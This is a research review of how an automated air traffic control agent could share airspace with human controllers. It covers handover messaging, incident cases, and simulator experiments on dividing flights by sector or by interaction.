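Handing flights over already takes up much of a controller's time. Welch and colleagues fitted their model to the peak traffic in 425 blocks of airspace in the north-eastern United States, and estimated 28 seconds of work for each flight's entry and exit together and 62 seconds for each conflict. At those rates, a controller team in one of the square sectors would spend 32 minutes of every hour on entries and exits and seven minutes on conflicts. Welch and colleagues inferred these times from the model rather than measuring them directly, and the times describe American sectors of nearly twenty years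 ago. They also calculated that halving the work of entries and exits would raise the total capacity of the airspace by 32%, compared with only 17% for halving the work of conflicts.

Controllers already make these handovers, so an automated neighbour would not add to their number, but controllers would be coordinating with an agent instead of a person. A test can easily omit this coordination. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), which sets out a framework for assessing such agents, fixes the conditions for each handover in advance and leaves solving conflicts by coordinating with adjacent sectors out of scope.

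## How would flights pass between an automated sector and a human one?

European control centres began linking their computers in the early 1980s so that controllers would no longer have to telephone the details of every flight to the next centre. An automated agent could use the same links. EUROCONTROL (2025) describes the messages in a draft sixth edition of its *Specification for On-Line Data Interchange*, which mainly covers flights between centres. For sectors within one centre, the European SWIM Registry, a catalogue of aviation data services, lists a service that software can use to take control of a flight, propose a handover or change the agreed entry and exit levels.

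In one of the specification's examples, a Boeing 757 flying from Malta to Birmingham leaves the Reims centre's airspace for London's at 35,000 feet. Suppose an automated agent controls the last sector on the Reims side and a human controls the first on the London side.

### From the automated sector to the human one

A set number of minutes before the flight reaches the boundary, the computer at Reims sends the one at London the flight's identity, aircraft type and route, and an estimate that it will cross a point called ALESO at 12:21. London's computer looks for a matching flight plan and refers any discrepancy to a member of staff. Controllers do not need to take part in this step. The agent would only have to keep its prediction of the flight's path accurate, because the estimate depends on it.

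The next message replaces the estimate controllers used to give by telephone. The expected time at ALESO is now 12:26. London's computer acknowledges the message automatically, and from then on the conditions bind both sides unless London's controller asks to change them. The acknowledgement means only that the computer could process the message, so a controller can be committed to a flight before looking at it. The same would happen with flights from an agent.

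The agent then has to get the aircraft to the agreed level in time. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* describes tests in which instructors from the British air traffic service NATS marked a rule-based agent called Hawk. In January 2025, three aircraft missed their exit levels, one by enough to involve two sectors above. Hawk's developers revised it, and in August every aircraft reached its exit level.

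None of these messages shows whether the flight will meet other traffic beyond the boundary. The planner checks for that today. To do the same, the agent would need the positions, levels and routes of the aircraft on the human side, and the clearances their crews have received. One existing message carries headings, speeds, climb rates and cleared levels, but it goes only from the sector giving up a flight to the sector receiving it. Other messages can share flight data more widely. But no message can carry a decision that London's controller has not entered anywhere, such as a plan to climb an aircraft in three minutes' time.

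As the aircraft nears the boundary, Reims's computer signals the start of the transfer and London's sends back the radio frequency for the crew. The transfer cannot begin while the two sides are still negotiating. If the aircraft has a data link, which carries text messages between controllers and crews, the agent can use it to send the frequency change, and the system then notifies London automatically. Otherwise, a controller tells the crew by voice and reports the change by hand. London's controller confirms when the crew have called in.

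The data link also has to be transferred, and an agent could do all of this without speaking. Reims's computer forwards the aircraft's data-link details to London, and the aircraft receives notice that London is the next centre. Once the aircraft's equipment has acknowledged the notice, London may open its own connection.

Between the frequency change and the boundary, London's controller can talk to an aircraft that is still in the agent's sector, but may not turn it or change its level without the agent's permission. The agent could give this in the change-of-frequency message, which has a field for releasing a flight from the agreed conditions.

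In one case from EUROCONTROL's 2015 study of incidents, a small turboprop called the next sector early and asked to descend. The controller there cleared it from 24,000 to 22,000 feet without a release, meaning permission from the previous sector. The turboprop was still in that sector, where an Airbus A320 was flying at 23,000 feet. The controller's screen showed the A320 in a background colour, partly hidden behind the turboprop's label. The aircraft came within 3.7 miles and 800 feet of each other. An agent should therefore release a flight only when none of its other traffic is in the way, and keep the crew on its own frequency until then.

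### From the human sector to the automated one

When a flight passes from a human sector to an automated one, the agent would take over steps that the draft specification reserves for people. The receiving controller must manually confirm radio contact and manually start any request for an early transfer. A centre would have to change these rules or count the agent as the controller.

The crew's first call also lets the controller check the level they report against the level agreed. In one incident that EUROCONTROL studied, a controller sent a Boeing 737 to the wrong sector. The crew reported climbing to 17,000 feet, but the receiving controller expected 21,000, missed the difference and cleared them higher. The 737 came within 3.2 miles and 300 feet of an Airbus A319. Software could easily compare the two levels, provided it understood the call.

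A centre could give the agent speech recognition and a synthetic voice, have a person answer the radio, or admit only aircraft with a data link. Even in a data-link sector, a crew with an emergency or a failed connection would probably still use the radio. The NATS tests of Hawk did not need speech because they passed instructions through the simulator's software.

Sometimes the crew do not call. EUROCONTROL describes an A319 that entered a sector without making contact, although the controller called it twice. It passed 900 feet above a military jet when the rules required 2,000. An agent would have to notice the missing call and ask the previous sector to contact the crew again.

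### Letters of agreement as data

Each centre's computer uses what EUROCONTROL calls "the filter" to check whether a flight fits the letter of agreement. The filter compares the flight's crossing point, level, airports, direct routes and timing with the letter, and can combine these conditions. A flight that fits goes ahead with the ordinary message. For any other flight, the computer sends a proposal that the receiving controller has to answer.

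An agent would need the same rules while it is planning, or it would keep steering flights towards exits that the filter then flags. De Rooij similarly concluded from a later simulator experiment, in which controllers and automation shared airspace, that the automation should work with the same letter-of-agreement constraints as the controllers and be able to issue the same instructions to reduce mixed conflicts.

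Two centres may encode the same letter as different data, and one purpose of the proposal procedure is to reveal such discrepancies. The 737 went to the wrong sector because the procedure had changed four weeks earlier and the controller had forgotten the change. An agent would not forget, but an outdated entry in its data would misdirect every flight the entry covered until somebody corrected it.

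Controllers also depart from written procedures. Near one airport in the EUROCONTROL study, departing aircraft were supposed to stay at 7,000 feet until they had passed all the local traffic, but controllers usually let them climb early, which required agreement from four other sectors. Once, a distracted coordinator did not finish calling those sectors, and a business jet came within 2.3 miles and 600 feet of another aircraft. An agent that followed only the written rule would hold flights down when controllers in neighbouring sectors expected them to climb. If it copied the custom, it would have to negotiate with four sectors each time.

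### Requests outside the letter

The crew of the 757 wants to cruise at 39,000 feet. If the letter does not allow them to cross at that level, the agent can propose it, and London's controller can accept the proposal, reject it or suggest another level. If no answer arrives before an agreed deadline, the system treats the proposal as rejected, warns the sender to telephone and discards any later answer.

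At 450 knots, the aircraft flies 7.5 miles during each minute of waiting, so the agent needs a safe plan for a refusal before it asks, such as keeping the flight at 35,000 feet. NATS similarly teaches trainees to issue clearances that would keep aircraft separated even if no further instruction followed. If London refuses the flight altogether, perhaps because of a storm, the agent has to turn the flight or hold it inside its own sector, and must have left enough room for that.

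Requests would take much more effort for a human controller to handle than for an agent. An agent could test a proposed level against its predicted traffic and reply within seconds, but every proposal it sent would interrupt a person. An agent that looked for a small saving on every flight could send more requests than the neighbouring controller could handle, so a centre might need to limit how many it sends.

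The telephone is also the backup when a message fails. Today the computer warns the controllers, and they call each other. An agent that cannot use a telephone would need a person to call on its behalf. EUROCONTROL allows up to one transmission error in 2,000 messages. If each of the 34 flights an hour that cross between the two square sectors needs about ten messages, an error could occur roughly every six hours.

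A flight that cuts 10 miles across the corner of a sector is inside it for 80 seconds, hardly long enough to justify two frequency changes. The draft specification has a "skip" procedure, in which the crew switch straight to the sector after next and the computers pass the handover messages through the one in between. EUROCONTROL's *OLDI message set* also lists a group of messages for crossing another unit's airspace. If controllers skipped the agent, it would have an aircraft in its sector that it could not instruct, and would have to keep its other flights clear of that aircraft. Controllers can also highlight a flight on a neighbour's screen, but they do this to make a conversation easier, so highlighting would be of little use to an agent that cannot talk.

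Skipping a sector is dangerous when its controllers do not know about the flight. In another of EUROCONTROL's cases, controllers in two sectors agreed that a military aircraft would climb through the edge of a third, but did not tell the third sector's controllers. The aircraft climbed at only about 500 feet a minute. A Boeing 737 was also in the third sector, but its crew had already changed to the next frequency, so the third sector's controller could speak to neither aircraft. The two aircraft came within 3 miles and 600 feet of each other.

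### Which aircraft should move?

Suppose a flight leaving the agent's sector will conflict, just past the boundary, with one leaving the human's sector. Controllers customarily resolve immediate problems before handing a flight over, but this custom does not determine whether the agent or the human should act, because each is handing over one of the two flights.

One rule is that the human always resolves the conflict. *Flight-Based Control Allocation* suggests that controllers might prefer this, because they could keep to a plan that the computer probably does not have. But they are likely to know less about the automated flight than about their own. In that paper, the controller can take flights back from the automation. Across a sector boundary, however, the controller can instruct only one of the two aircraft, so the human's flight would always give way, even when the agent could move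 its own more easily.

If the agent always acts, the controller's plan stays intact and the rule is easy to remember. But other traffic may leave the agent no room to move its flight, or the crew may already have changed frequency. A controller who is unsure whether the agent is acting may also move the other aircraft, so the agent would need a deadline for announcing its solution, after which the human takes over.

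Flight-centric control has a third rule, the "less impacted flight". Software works out possible solutions to a conflict and picks the flight that they would disturb less. If avoiding the conflict would add two miles to one flight or six to the other, the first flight's controller acts. Martins, Finck and colleagues, in *Feasibility study of Flight Centric Mode of Operations*, tried this in January 2019 with eleven controllers in a simulation of the upper airspace over Hungary. Up to ten of them shared the airspace without sectors, with about 55 aircraft at a time in medium traffic and 73 in heavy traffic.

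The controllers generally agreed that the system made it clear who should act, and they liked having less to discuss. But they did not always agree with its choice of who should act, and four reported having to coordinate with more than one colleague over a single conflict. They missed the electronic coordination they had at work and asked for a display that would immediately highlight a colleague's new instruction. Conflicts with traffic outside the shared airspace were harder because a call to another sector had to wait until both controllers were free.

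It is difficult to tell how much of this was due to the rule, because the controllers were also using an unfamiliar prototype and disliked many of the manoeuvres the software suggested. Everyone who had to act was human. With an automated sector, the "less impacted flight" rule would save some distance, but the controller would have to check each time whether they or the agent should act. If the boundary splits only a few conflicts an hour, as in the square sectors, a rule that the agent acts first, with a deadline, may be worth the extra distance flown.

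### When both agents act

Without a rule for who resolves a conflict, the human controller and the automated agent can undo each other's solutions. Suppose that two flights at 35,000 feet are on crossing paths, 60 miles apart and closing at about 10 miles a minute. The human and the agent each clear their own flight to 37,000 feet, which would work if the other flight stayed at 35,000. A minute later, the flights are 50 miles apart and heading for the same level, so both controllers send their flights back to 35,000. At 40 miles, the original conflict has returned, and each crew has received two instructions that did not resolve it.

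Two human controllers would probably phone each other after the first exchange. An automated agent that recalculates every few seconds could change its plan several times before the human controller had reacted once. None of the studies reviewed here measured this at the boundary of an automated sector. The closest evidence comes from NASA's simulation, in which controllers and automation clashed.

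The draft specification has rules to stop the two sides from changing the terms for one flight at the same time. Only the receiving side may send a counter-proposal, and neither side may open a new exchange about a flight while an earlier one is unanswered. If a counter-proposal crosses with a revision from the sending side, the system processes the revision and leaves the counter-proposal unacknowledged. These rules do not prevent the clash at 37,000 feet, because it involves two flights, each with its own exchange, and the human and the agent may each clear a flight to a new level inside their own sector.

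Deciding in advance who moves would break the cycle. The agent could also announce a manoeuvre before issuing it, then keep to that plan for a minute or two unless safety required a change. This would also reduce changes to exit conditions. Under the draft rules, any change to a flight's agreed level or route triggers a new message to the next sector, so an agent that constantly improved its plans would keep revising the conditions it had agreed.

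### What controllers pick up from each other

The incidents in EUROCONTROL's study show several ways that work between two people can go wrong. Besides the early frequency changes and missing coordination, about a third of the losses of separation involved a faulty or inadequate plan that nobody corrected. Ambiguous wording caused some misunderstandings. One controller said that a flight was stopping its descent at 28,000 feet "because of the 27", meaning an aircraft at 27,000 feet. Two aircraft were at that level, and the colleague watched the wrong one.

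EUROCONTROL's analysts judged that electronic coordination could have prevented around half of the losses in their sample, clearer wording and procedures around a quarter, and an alarm that takes account of the crew's selected level about 60%. These figures overlap, and because the sample contains only incidents, it cannot be used to estimate how often handovers fail. An agent would always coordinate electronically, so it should avoid many of these errors, but it could still send a clear message about a bad plan. SKYbrary's *Conflict Detection with Adjacent Sectors* recommends combining electronic coordination with other safeguards, and the possible alerts it lists include one for aircraft that will not meet their agreed entry or exit conditions.

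Messages can also leave out the reason for a request. During a storm, one controller asked a neighbour to stop an A320's climb at 34,000 feet but did not mention the A321 coming the other way at 35,000. The neighbour later let the A320 climb, and the two aircraft lost separation. An agent should therefore include the reason with its request, and the human's reply should also include a reason.

*Flight-Based Control Allocation* points out that experienced colleagues also read each other's body language and tone of voice. A centre could give the agent rough substitutes, such as the number of aircraft its neighbour is handling or how long proposals have gone unanswered. What people overhear would be harder to replace. In one of the incidents, a Boeing 777 and a business jet were converging in a sector whose controller was talking to neither of them. A controller elsewhere noticed and warned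 the planner responsible for the 777. The planner of the sector in between happened to overhear this and warned the planner responsible for the jet.

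## What did controllers do when offered a division by sector?

In a simulator experiment, researchers from Delft and the Maastricht centre asked six working controllers to each decide which flights to give to an automated agent. Colours on the screen suggested an allocation, which followed a sector boundary for two of the six. *Flight Allocation in Shared Human-Automation En-Route Air Traffic Control* (de Rooij, Borst and colleagues, 2021) was the first account of the experiment. *Flight-Based Control Allocation* gives a fuller one, and de Rooij's thesis adds figures for each participant.

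### One controller for both sectors

Each participant controlled all the traffic in two neighbouring Maastricht sectors, Delta and Jever, over the Netherlands and part of Germany. The centre does not combine these sectors in practice. The researchers chose them because they are about the same size, although only Delta's traffic had a clear hotspot.

The traffic came from an ordinary day in February 2020, just before the pandemic. In 95 minutes, 104 flights passed through the area, with 15 to 30 present at a time. Sixty-seven flights entered and left at the same level, 22 had to climb and 15 had to descend. The peak was higher than a Maastricht controller would normally accept in an area of this size, because the agent would take some of the flights and nobody had to talk on the radio.

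The participants had almost 15 years of experience on average. Four held licences for the group of sectors that includes Delta and Jever, and the other two worked elsewhere at Maastricht. After ten minutes of training, each took over the traffic as if starting a shift. The simulator issued scripted clearances for the first five minutes, and the participant then had control for 90 minutes. An observer asked participants to explain their decisions as they worked, and every three minutes the participants rated their workload on a scale from 0 to 100.

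When a flight approached, the participant clicked on its callsign and either took it or delegated it to the agent. A green label suggested taking the flight and a blue one suggested delegating it. Participants did not know what rule determined the colours. They could ignore the suggestions, and could take back or delegate any flight at any time.

### What the agent could and could not do

The agent followed fixed rules, which the researchers kept simple so that controllers could predict what it would do. De Rooij's thesis notes that this first experiment used a slightly simpler version of the algorithm than the one it describes, which was used in a later experiment. In that version, the program checked every 30 seconds for conflicts between automated flights in the next eight minutes. If one of the two aircraft was climbing or descending, the program stopped the climb or descent. If both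 were level, it moved one down 1,000 feet, or up if there was no room below, and returned it to its exit level once the other had passed.

The program then cleared each flight to the free level closest to its required exit level. Flights climbed as early as possible and descended as late as possible. The agent handled conflicts one pair of aircraft at a time and could not detect problems involving three or more. The experiment therefore could not show whether a single agent benefits from planning all the traffic in a sector together, which is one of the expected benefits of sector allocation.

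The agent never turned an aircraft or gave it a more direct route. If an automated flight came into conflict with a manual one, the controller had to resolve the conflict. The controller also had to transfer every flight to the next sector, including those the agent had controlled throughout. The agent's clearances appeared in the aircraft labels, but the agent did not show what it would do next.

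### How the two controllers responded

The table shows what percentage of the total flight time in that sector each participant delegated to the agent.

| Controller | Flights suggested for the agent | Delegated in Jever | Delegated in Delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Those changing level by more than 2,000 feet | 73% | 81% |
| 2 | Those changing level by 2,000 feet or less | 75% | 89% |
| 3 | All flights in Jever | 95% | 46% |
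| 4 | All flights in Delta | 82% | 90% |
| 5 | None | 84% | 83% |
| 6 | All | 68% | 78% |

Controller 3 noticed during the run that the colours marked one whole sector for the agent, and tried to keep to that. He usually delegated flights that crossed from Delta into Jever, explaining that a lone manual flight in a mostly automated area was difficult to handle. He was less consistent in the other direction, leaving many flights with the agent after they had crossed into Delta. As a result, the agent had 46% of the flight time in Delta, which was meant to be entirely manual.

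The way the suggestions worked probably contributed to that figure. A flight's colour depended on the sector in which it first entered the area, until the controller made a choice, which the colour then showed instead. A flight that entered through Jever therefore reached Delta already blue, and nothing on the screen suggested taking it back. The simulator changed the agent automatically at the internal boundary only during the first five minutes. In a real division by sector, the handover would reassign the flight, so the controller would not have to remember to do it.

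Controller 4 received the opposite suggestion, with Delta for the agent and Jever for himself, but delegated nearly everything in both sectors. The agent's share was 8 percentage points higher in Delta. This is no sign that he divided the traffic by sector, because Controllers 1, 2 and 6, whose suggestions had nothing to do with sectors, also delegated more in Delta, by 8 to 14 points.

After about an hour (De Rooij and colleagues originally put it at about 50 minutes), Controller 4 took back a substantial number of flights and deliberately redirected them. He called this a "test of the automation" and wanted to see how the agent handled a more complex situation. He said he was comfortable with only monitoring, but the researchers suspect he was bored. We can't tell from one person's behaviour whether he acted out of boredom or curiosity. Either way, his role was closer to supervising an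 automated sector than to controlling a neighbouring one.

The two suggestions also differed in difficulty. Controller 3 was asked to keep the sector with the hotspot and give away the other, and Controller 4 was asked to do the reverse. Either the difference in difficulty or a difference in temperament could explain why only one of them followed the suggestion, but with one participant for each version, there is no way to tell which.

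Most of the others paid little attention to their suggestions too. Controller 5's colours suggested keeping every flight, but the controller delegated more than four-fifths of the flight time. Controller 6's colours suggested delegating everything, but the controller kept about a quarter. Three of the six said they had not considered the suggestions at all. *Developing a complexity-based flight allocator for a shared human-automation air traffic control* (Verkade, 2026) describes a similar outcome in a recent Delft experiment, where two professional controllers changed many of the allocations by hand, although those suggestions came from a more elaborate program that counted how many other flights each new arrival was likely to affect. Controller 4's refusal to divide the traffic by sector is therefore only weak evidence against that division.

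### Why controllers took flights back

Across the six runs, controllers controlled flights manually for only 23% of the flight time but issued 51% of the clearances. They often took a flight, gave it one instruction and delegated it again. Of the flights that changed hands, 43% spent less than a minute with the controller.

Controllers made many of these brief interventions to give an aircraft a direct route, which the agent could not do. The participants said they would have delegated more flights if it could. Controller 5 sent more than 50 flights on direct routes, while Controller 3 sent hardly any. Controller 3 may have liked direct routes less, but his attempt to leave Jever to the agent would also have kept him from issuing them there. An agent that controlled its own sector would need to be able to issue direct routes, because nobody else could shorten its flights' routes.

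Controllers also intervened when flights had to climb or descend. The agent issued 70% of all level clearances, but controllers sometimes took over a flight just before it was due to descend so that the agent could not start the descent unexpectedly. Of the flights that entered and exited the area at the same level, 70% stayed with the agent for 95% of their time there. Of those that had to change level, 50% did.

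Participants ranked the traffic immediately around a flight highly among the reasons for their choices. If most nearby flights were manual, delegating a single one added too much uncertainty. Controller 3 complained about the reverse situation, a lone manual flight among automated ones. Both suggest that controllers prefer neighbouring aircraft to be under the same agent. A division by sector would achieve that everywhere except near the boundary.

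None of the six controllers took a flight's distance from the next sector into account, although some said that an automatic allocation should. One did consider the boundary with the airspace below. That controller kept a Beluga, a large cargo aircraft flying slowly and close to the floor of the area, under manual control because it might disturb traffic below or be disturbed by it. The simulation had no such traffic, but *Flight-Based Control Allocation* suggests that the other controllers might have done the same if it had.

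### What they thought of dividing by sector

After the run, the researchers asked all six participants about every scheme, including those they had not received. Three rejected sector allocation outright, saying that the decision to delegate a flight should depend on the situation and not on the sector it was in. Two, one of them Controller 3, saw some use for it when one sector was busy or needed more concentration. The sixth did not comment. De Rooij writes in the summary of his thesis that a majority of participants rejected the idea, but three is a majority only of the five who gave an opinion.

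At least two of the three controllers who rejected division by sector had never tried it. Only Controllers 3 and 4 had received a sector-based suggestion, and Controller 3 was one of the two who saw some use for it. The published accounts do not identify Controller 4's answer.

Their objection also applies more to the experiment than to a sector that an agent runs separately. The participants were in charge of the whole area and could decide flight by flight, so a fixed boundary would have taken that choice away. A controller who works only the manual sector doesn't have that choice to begin with, because a colleague already controls the flights next door. The objection still matters somewhat to the system's designers, because a fixed boundary leaves the agent with the hard situations in its own sector and the human with the easy flights in the other.

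Five of the six participants responded favourably to automating every flight in both sectors, provided that the agent worked well and the supervising controller could take over at any moment. At least two of the people who rejected automating one sector must therefore have been open to automating both. They are unlikely to have objected to giving an agent all the traffic in a block of airspace, so the fixed boundary more likely bothered them. Four participants also liked keeping everything manual, because it left them free to choose what to delegate and when.

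Before the run, participants answered questions about which tasks they would give to a machine. They were willing to let software transfer flights between sectors if they could refuse a transfer or start one early. An agent in the next sector would have to let the human controller do both.

### Workload and attention

Workload did not fall as the share of delegated flights rose. Controller 5, who delegated most of the traffic, gave steady ratings between 15 and 24 out of 100, while the ratings of Controllers 3 and 4 varied considerably. The researchers think workload did not fall because controllers still issued about half of the clearances. Workload was already low because the traffic was fairly light and there was no radio. In the final questionnaire, the participants still judged that the agent had eased their workload overall.

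All six said they paid less attention to the blue flights, much as they would to flights they had already transferred, even though they knew they were still responsible for the blue ones. They could estimate the overall share they had delegated to within eight percentage points of the median over the run, but knowing that the agent has four-fifths of the traffic does not help a controller notice a particular aircraft.

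One participant learned of a conflict between an automated flight and a manual one only from the short-term alarm. He said the automated aircraft had emerged from "a sea of blue aircraft". The researchers had not planned the conflict, and it was the only one of its kind that a controller failed to prevent in good time. In his thesis, de Rooij compares it to a "gray swan", an event that people know is possible but do not expect.

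The case is relevant to the boundary of an automated sector. A controller responsible only for the manual side could safely ignore most aircraft on the automated side, but would have to pick out the few that were about to cross the boundary or pass close to it. The experiment did not measure how well controllers do this, but one failure in six runs of light traffic is a reason to have the agent point out such flights.

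The participants rated their overall awareness of the traffic as "okay", the middle of five options, and felt that the agent had made it somewhat worse. They complained mainly that they could not see the agent's plans. All of them wanted to know at least where it would begin and end a climb or descent.

### How trust changed

At the start, the participants said they trusted automation in general, but after ten minutes of training most distrusted this agent. Most of that trust had returned by the end of the run, and they said this was mainly because they had seen the agent perform well. The researchers add that the conditions helped, since the agent's rules were "perfect" for a simulation in which nothing unexpected happened, and it was always clear who controlled which flight. Sector allocation would also make it clear who controlled each flight. Even so, only Controller 4 described working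 with the agent as teamwork.

Experience can also reduce trust. Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, asked controllers to think aloud while they watched two newer agents, Hawk and Falcon, in a simulated sector. Hawk is the agent that NATS instructors marked, and Falcon plans the paths of all the aircraft together. The controllers often judged that the agents fell short of good controlling, and one described "a sort of increasing amount of negativity" as an agent repeatedly failed to plan early for a pair of aircraft. The two controllers in Verkade's experiment also had little trust in the automation, even though it could issue direct routes. Trust rose at Delft with one predictable agent in an easy simulation, and the same rise cannot be assumed for the more capable agent that a whole sector would need.

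### What the experiment cannot show

The most important limit is that one person was responsible for both sectors, so no flight passed from an agent with authority over one sector to a human with authority over the other. Nobody had to negotiate an exit level across the boundary, wait for a reply or work out what a neighbour intended. Controller 3's run was closer to supervising an automated area while working a manual one. He could take back any flight in Jever that worried him, which a controller beside a separate automated sector could not do. He also had to keep watching Jever, which such a controller ideally would not have to do.

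Some of the simplifications probably made the agent look less useful than a better one would, because controllers had to keep returning to delegated traffic to do tasks that the agent could not. Other simplifications made the agent's job easier. There was no wind, and there were no emergencies or pilot requests. Crews carried out every instruction at once, and neither the agent nor any aircraft failed. Two participants found the aircraft's behaviour unrealistic, particularly how fast they climbed. Since some simplifications may have reduced the amount of traffic that controllers delegated and others may have increased it, that amount is a poor guide to how much they would hand over in practice.

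The experiment also had no run without the agent, and each participant worked with only one set of suggestions. The researchers ran no statistical tests, and de Rooij concludes that no firm comparison between participants or schemes is possible. Effects such as boredom or loss of skill may take much longer than ninety minutes to appear.

To test sector allocation, researchers would have to give the agent one sector, including every handover, and make the controller responsible only for the sector beside it. They could then run the same traffic with human controllers in both sectors to see what difference the agent made. De Rooij fixed the allocation in advance in a later experiment with fourteen controllers, but he compared two forms of mixed allocation.

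## How does mixed control across the whole airspace work, and how does it compare?

Under mixed allocation, no boundary divides the automated agent's flights from the human controller's, so the division of control depends entirely on the rule that assigns each flight. Controllers have tried several such rules in simulators, so there is more evidence about mixed allocation than about dividing control by sector.

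### From sharing conflicts to sharing flights

In the 1990s, Frédéric Vanderhaegen, Jean-Michel Hoc and other French researchers experimented with dividing conflicts between controllers and a machine. An agent assigned a whole conflict can move either aircraft, but a conflict lasts only a few minutes, and somebody still has to guide both aircraft to their exits afterwards. De Rooij assigns whole flights instead, and cites a 1994 paper by Vanderhaegen and colleagues as early work on delegating flights to automation.

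Also in 1994, Drew and Makins looked for "problem-free" flights that the planner could control by data link while the executive handled the rest. De Rooij and colleagues argue that setting such flights aside does little to reduce controllers' workload, because controllers already pay them little attention. They conclude that an automated agent should also take some flights that need active control.

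Flight-centric control, a sectorless method developed largely for human controllers, is the most developed way of dividing traffic flight by flight. According to Finck, merging six ordinary sectors would put 60 to 90 aircraft on each controller's screen, so software has to hide those that cannot affect the controller's own flights. In a simulation over Hungary by Martins and colleagues, a program assigned each arriving flight to a controller based on the flight's route, each controller's current number of aircraft, the likely conflicts, and the amount of climbing and descending.

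The controllers complained that the program sometimes assigned two conflicting flights to different people when one person should have handled both. Martins and colleagues reply that even a better program could not predict every change of path that a controller orders or a pilot requests. Any rule that assigns a flight on entry has the same limit, because later clearances can make the prediction behind the assignment wrong.

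That simulation also compared flight-centric control with ordinary sectors, using ten controllers at a time in both cases. In medium traffic, the controllers' ratings of their own awareness averaged 5.5 with sectors, compared with 4.2 in the first run without them and 5.1 by the third. The comparison favoured sectors because the controllers worked in pairs there and used software they knew well. All the controllers were human, so the ratings show only that controllers need time to get used to sharing airspace flight by flight. As of 2025, de Rooij could find no centre using flight-centric control, more than two decades after the idea was first published.

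Finck proposes eventually adding a digital controller to the flight-centric team. It would begin with level flights that meet no other traffic, and the human would handle the climbs, descents and conflicts. De Rooij and colleagues, at Delft and Maastricht, start from a more familiar arrangement. They keep the sector and leave its human controller responsible for everything in it, including the delegated flights.

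### What makes a single flight difficult?

To give the agent the easy flights, a centre needs a way to identify them. Most existing measures, such as counts of climbing aircraft or crossing points, describe a whole sector and can mislead when applied to one flight. An aircraft may cross the busiest part of a sector at a level no other aircraft is using and need no attention.

De Rooij showed 36 still radar images to each of 15 Maastricht controllers. The background traffic stayed the same, but one flight's position and the level it had to reach varied between images. The controllers rated how complex it would be to guide that flight to its exit and marked the other aircraft that influenced their rating.

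The controllers marked only 10% of the aircraft they were shown. Within each sector, all five agreed on 84% to 88% of the aircraft, though many were plainly irrelevant and so easy to agree on. Flights with more marked aircraft around them tended to get higher ratings, but the correlation was moderate.

De Rooij then trained one program to predict the marks and another to predict the ratings. Among aircraft on which all five controllers agreed, the first program found 89% of those they had marked. Its most useful predictor was how close the two aircraft would pass, followed by whether their altitudes would overlap at any point. Controllers had marked 17 of the 4,492 aircraft with no such overlap. The second program explained only 16% of the variation in the ratings.

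Software can therefore predict which flights will affect each other much better than it can predict how difficult a controller will find a given flight. This favours allocating flights by their interactions rather than by a difficulty score. The test used only still pictures and one traffic sample per sector, and the programs assumed that aircraft would keep flying straight ahead.

Verkade built an allocator on a similar filter by Kumbhar and colleagues, which checks whether two flights overlap in altitude, path and time. The filter picked out the aircraft that controllers considered relevant with about 90% success. The allocator counts each new flight's likely interactions and how many of them would be with the other agent's flights. It also keeps a minimum number of flights for each agent, so that the human is never left with almost nothing to do.

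### How the two rules assign a flight

De Rooij designed a flow-based rule and an interaction-based rule for the same traffic over Belgium and Luxembourg, and aimed to give each agent half the flights.

The flow-based rule starts with overflights, which controllers most often name as the flights to automate first. Only 14% of the flights in the sample entered and left at the same level. Counting every flight that changed level by less than 5,000 feet as an overflight raised the share to 36%, and adding the streams to and from Amsterdam raised it to 51%. The rule uses only information in the flight plan, so a computer can assign each flight as it approaches without considering other flights. A centre can move flights between the automated agent and human controllers by changing the 5,000-foot limit or adding a stream.

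The choice of stream matters to controllers. De Rooij cites a study by Gil and colleagues (2023) in which controllers disliked an allocation based only on the direction from which flights arrived. The main weakness of dividing flights by stream is that streams cross. An automated overflight at 35,000 feet can meet a human-controlled flight climbing out of London, and the rule does not account for this.

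The interaction-based rule depends on predicting such meetings. De Rooij simulated every flight twice, once along its filed route and once on the most direct path to its exit. In both versions, the flights climbed as early and descended as late as possible. The program checked the next eight minutes for pairs that would come within 10 miles, twice the required distance, and gave both flights in each pair to the same agent.

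The rule can produce chains. If flight A affects B, and B affects C, all three should go to one agent even if A and C never come near each other. In dense traffic, a chain could link most of the flights in a sector, and a centre that wanted an even split would have to break it and accept some mixed conflicts. Sector allocation can be seen as a cruder version of the same rule, because it gives flights to one agent based only on their being near each other. It needs no prediction, but it breaks every chain that crosses the sector boundary.

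Another experiment suggests why mixed conflicts are demanding. De Rooij asked ten controllers to solve conflicts in still pictures, then added one or two unfamiliar automated flights. He could not reliably measure the extra effort, but the time controllers took to find conflicts depended mainly on the number of unfamiliar flights and much less on the total number of flights. In a mixed sector, a controller who has been ignoring the automated flights has many unfamiliar aircraft nearby.

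### Fourteen controllers over Brussels

De Rooij compared the two rules with fourteen controllers licensed for Maastricht's Brussels sector group, which covers Belgium and Luxembourg. Each controller handled the same 25 minutes of simulated traffic under both rules, and half started with one rule and half with the other. The traffic came from a Saturday evening in September 2023 and included 88 flights, with 25 to 35 under control at a time. Four pairs of controllers had handled the original traffic in four sectors. In the simulator, each controller handled all four sectors alone, but had no radio calls to answer, and about half the flights were automated.

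The agent could do more than the one in the earlier six-controller study. It accepted and transferred its own flights, gave them direct routes, and solved conflicts between them by changing their levels. It also pointed out mixed conflicts up to eight minutes ahead, but the controller always had to solve them. Controllers could not take back an automated flight or delegate one of their own, as they could in the earlier study.

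Random allocation with an even split would have divided half of all interacting pairs between the controller and the automated agent, by the 2p(1 − p) formula. The interaction-based rule was meant to divide far fewer, and the controllers' checks suggest that it did. Maastricht's controllers have a tool that shows how close two aircraft will pass. In the first 20 minutes of each run, they had it in use for about 18 different pairs on average under both the flow-based and interaction-based rules. Most of these were mixed pairs under flow-based allocation, while mixed and manual pairs were about equally common under interaction-based allocation. The shift was large and statistically significant. However, use of the tool measures attention rather than actual conflicts, and the count includes pairs that the automated agent had pointed out.

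The short-term alarm sounded eight times, each time for a different controller and always under flow-based allocation. The main cause was that the agent lacked a rule from a letter of agreement, which requires flights to Amsterdam to be down to 25,000 feet ten miles before a point near the Dutch border. The agent aimed to reach that level at the point itself, so its flights stayed high for too long and got in the way of a westbound flight under human control. The other six controllers had steered the westbound flight around the area in good time.

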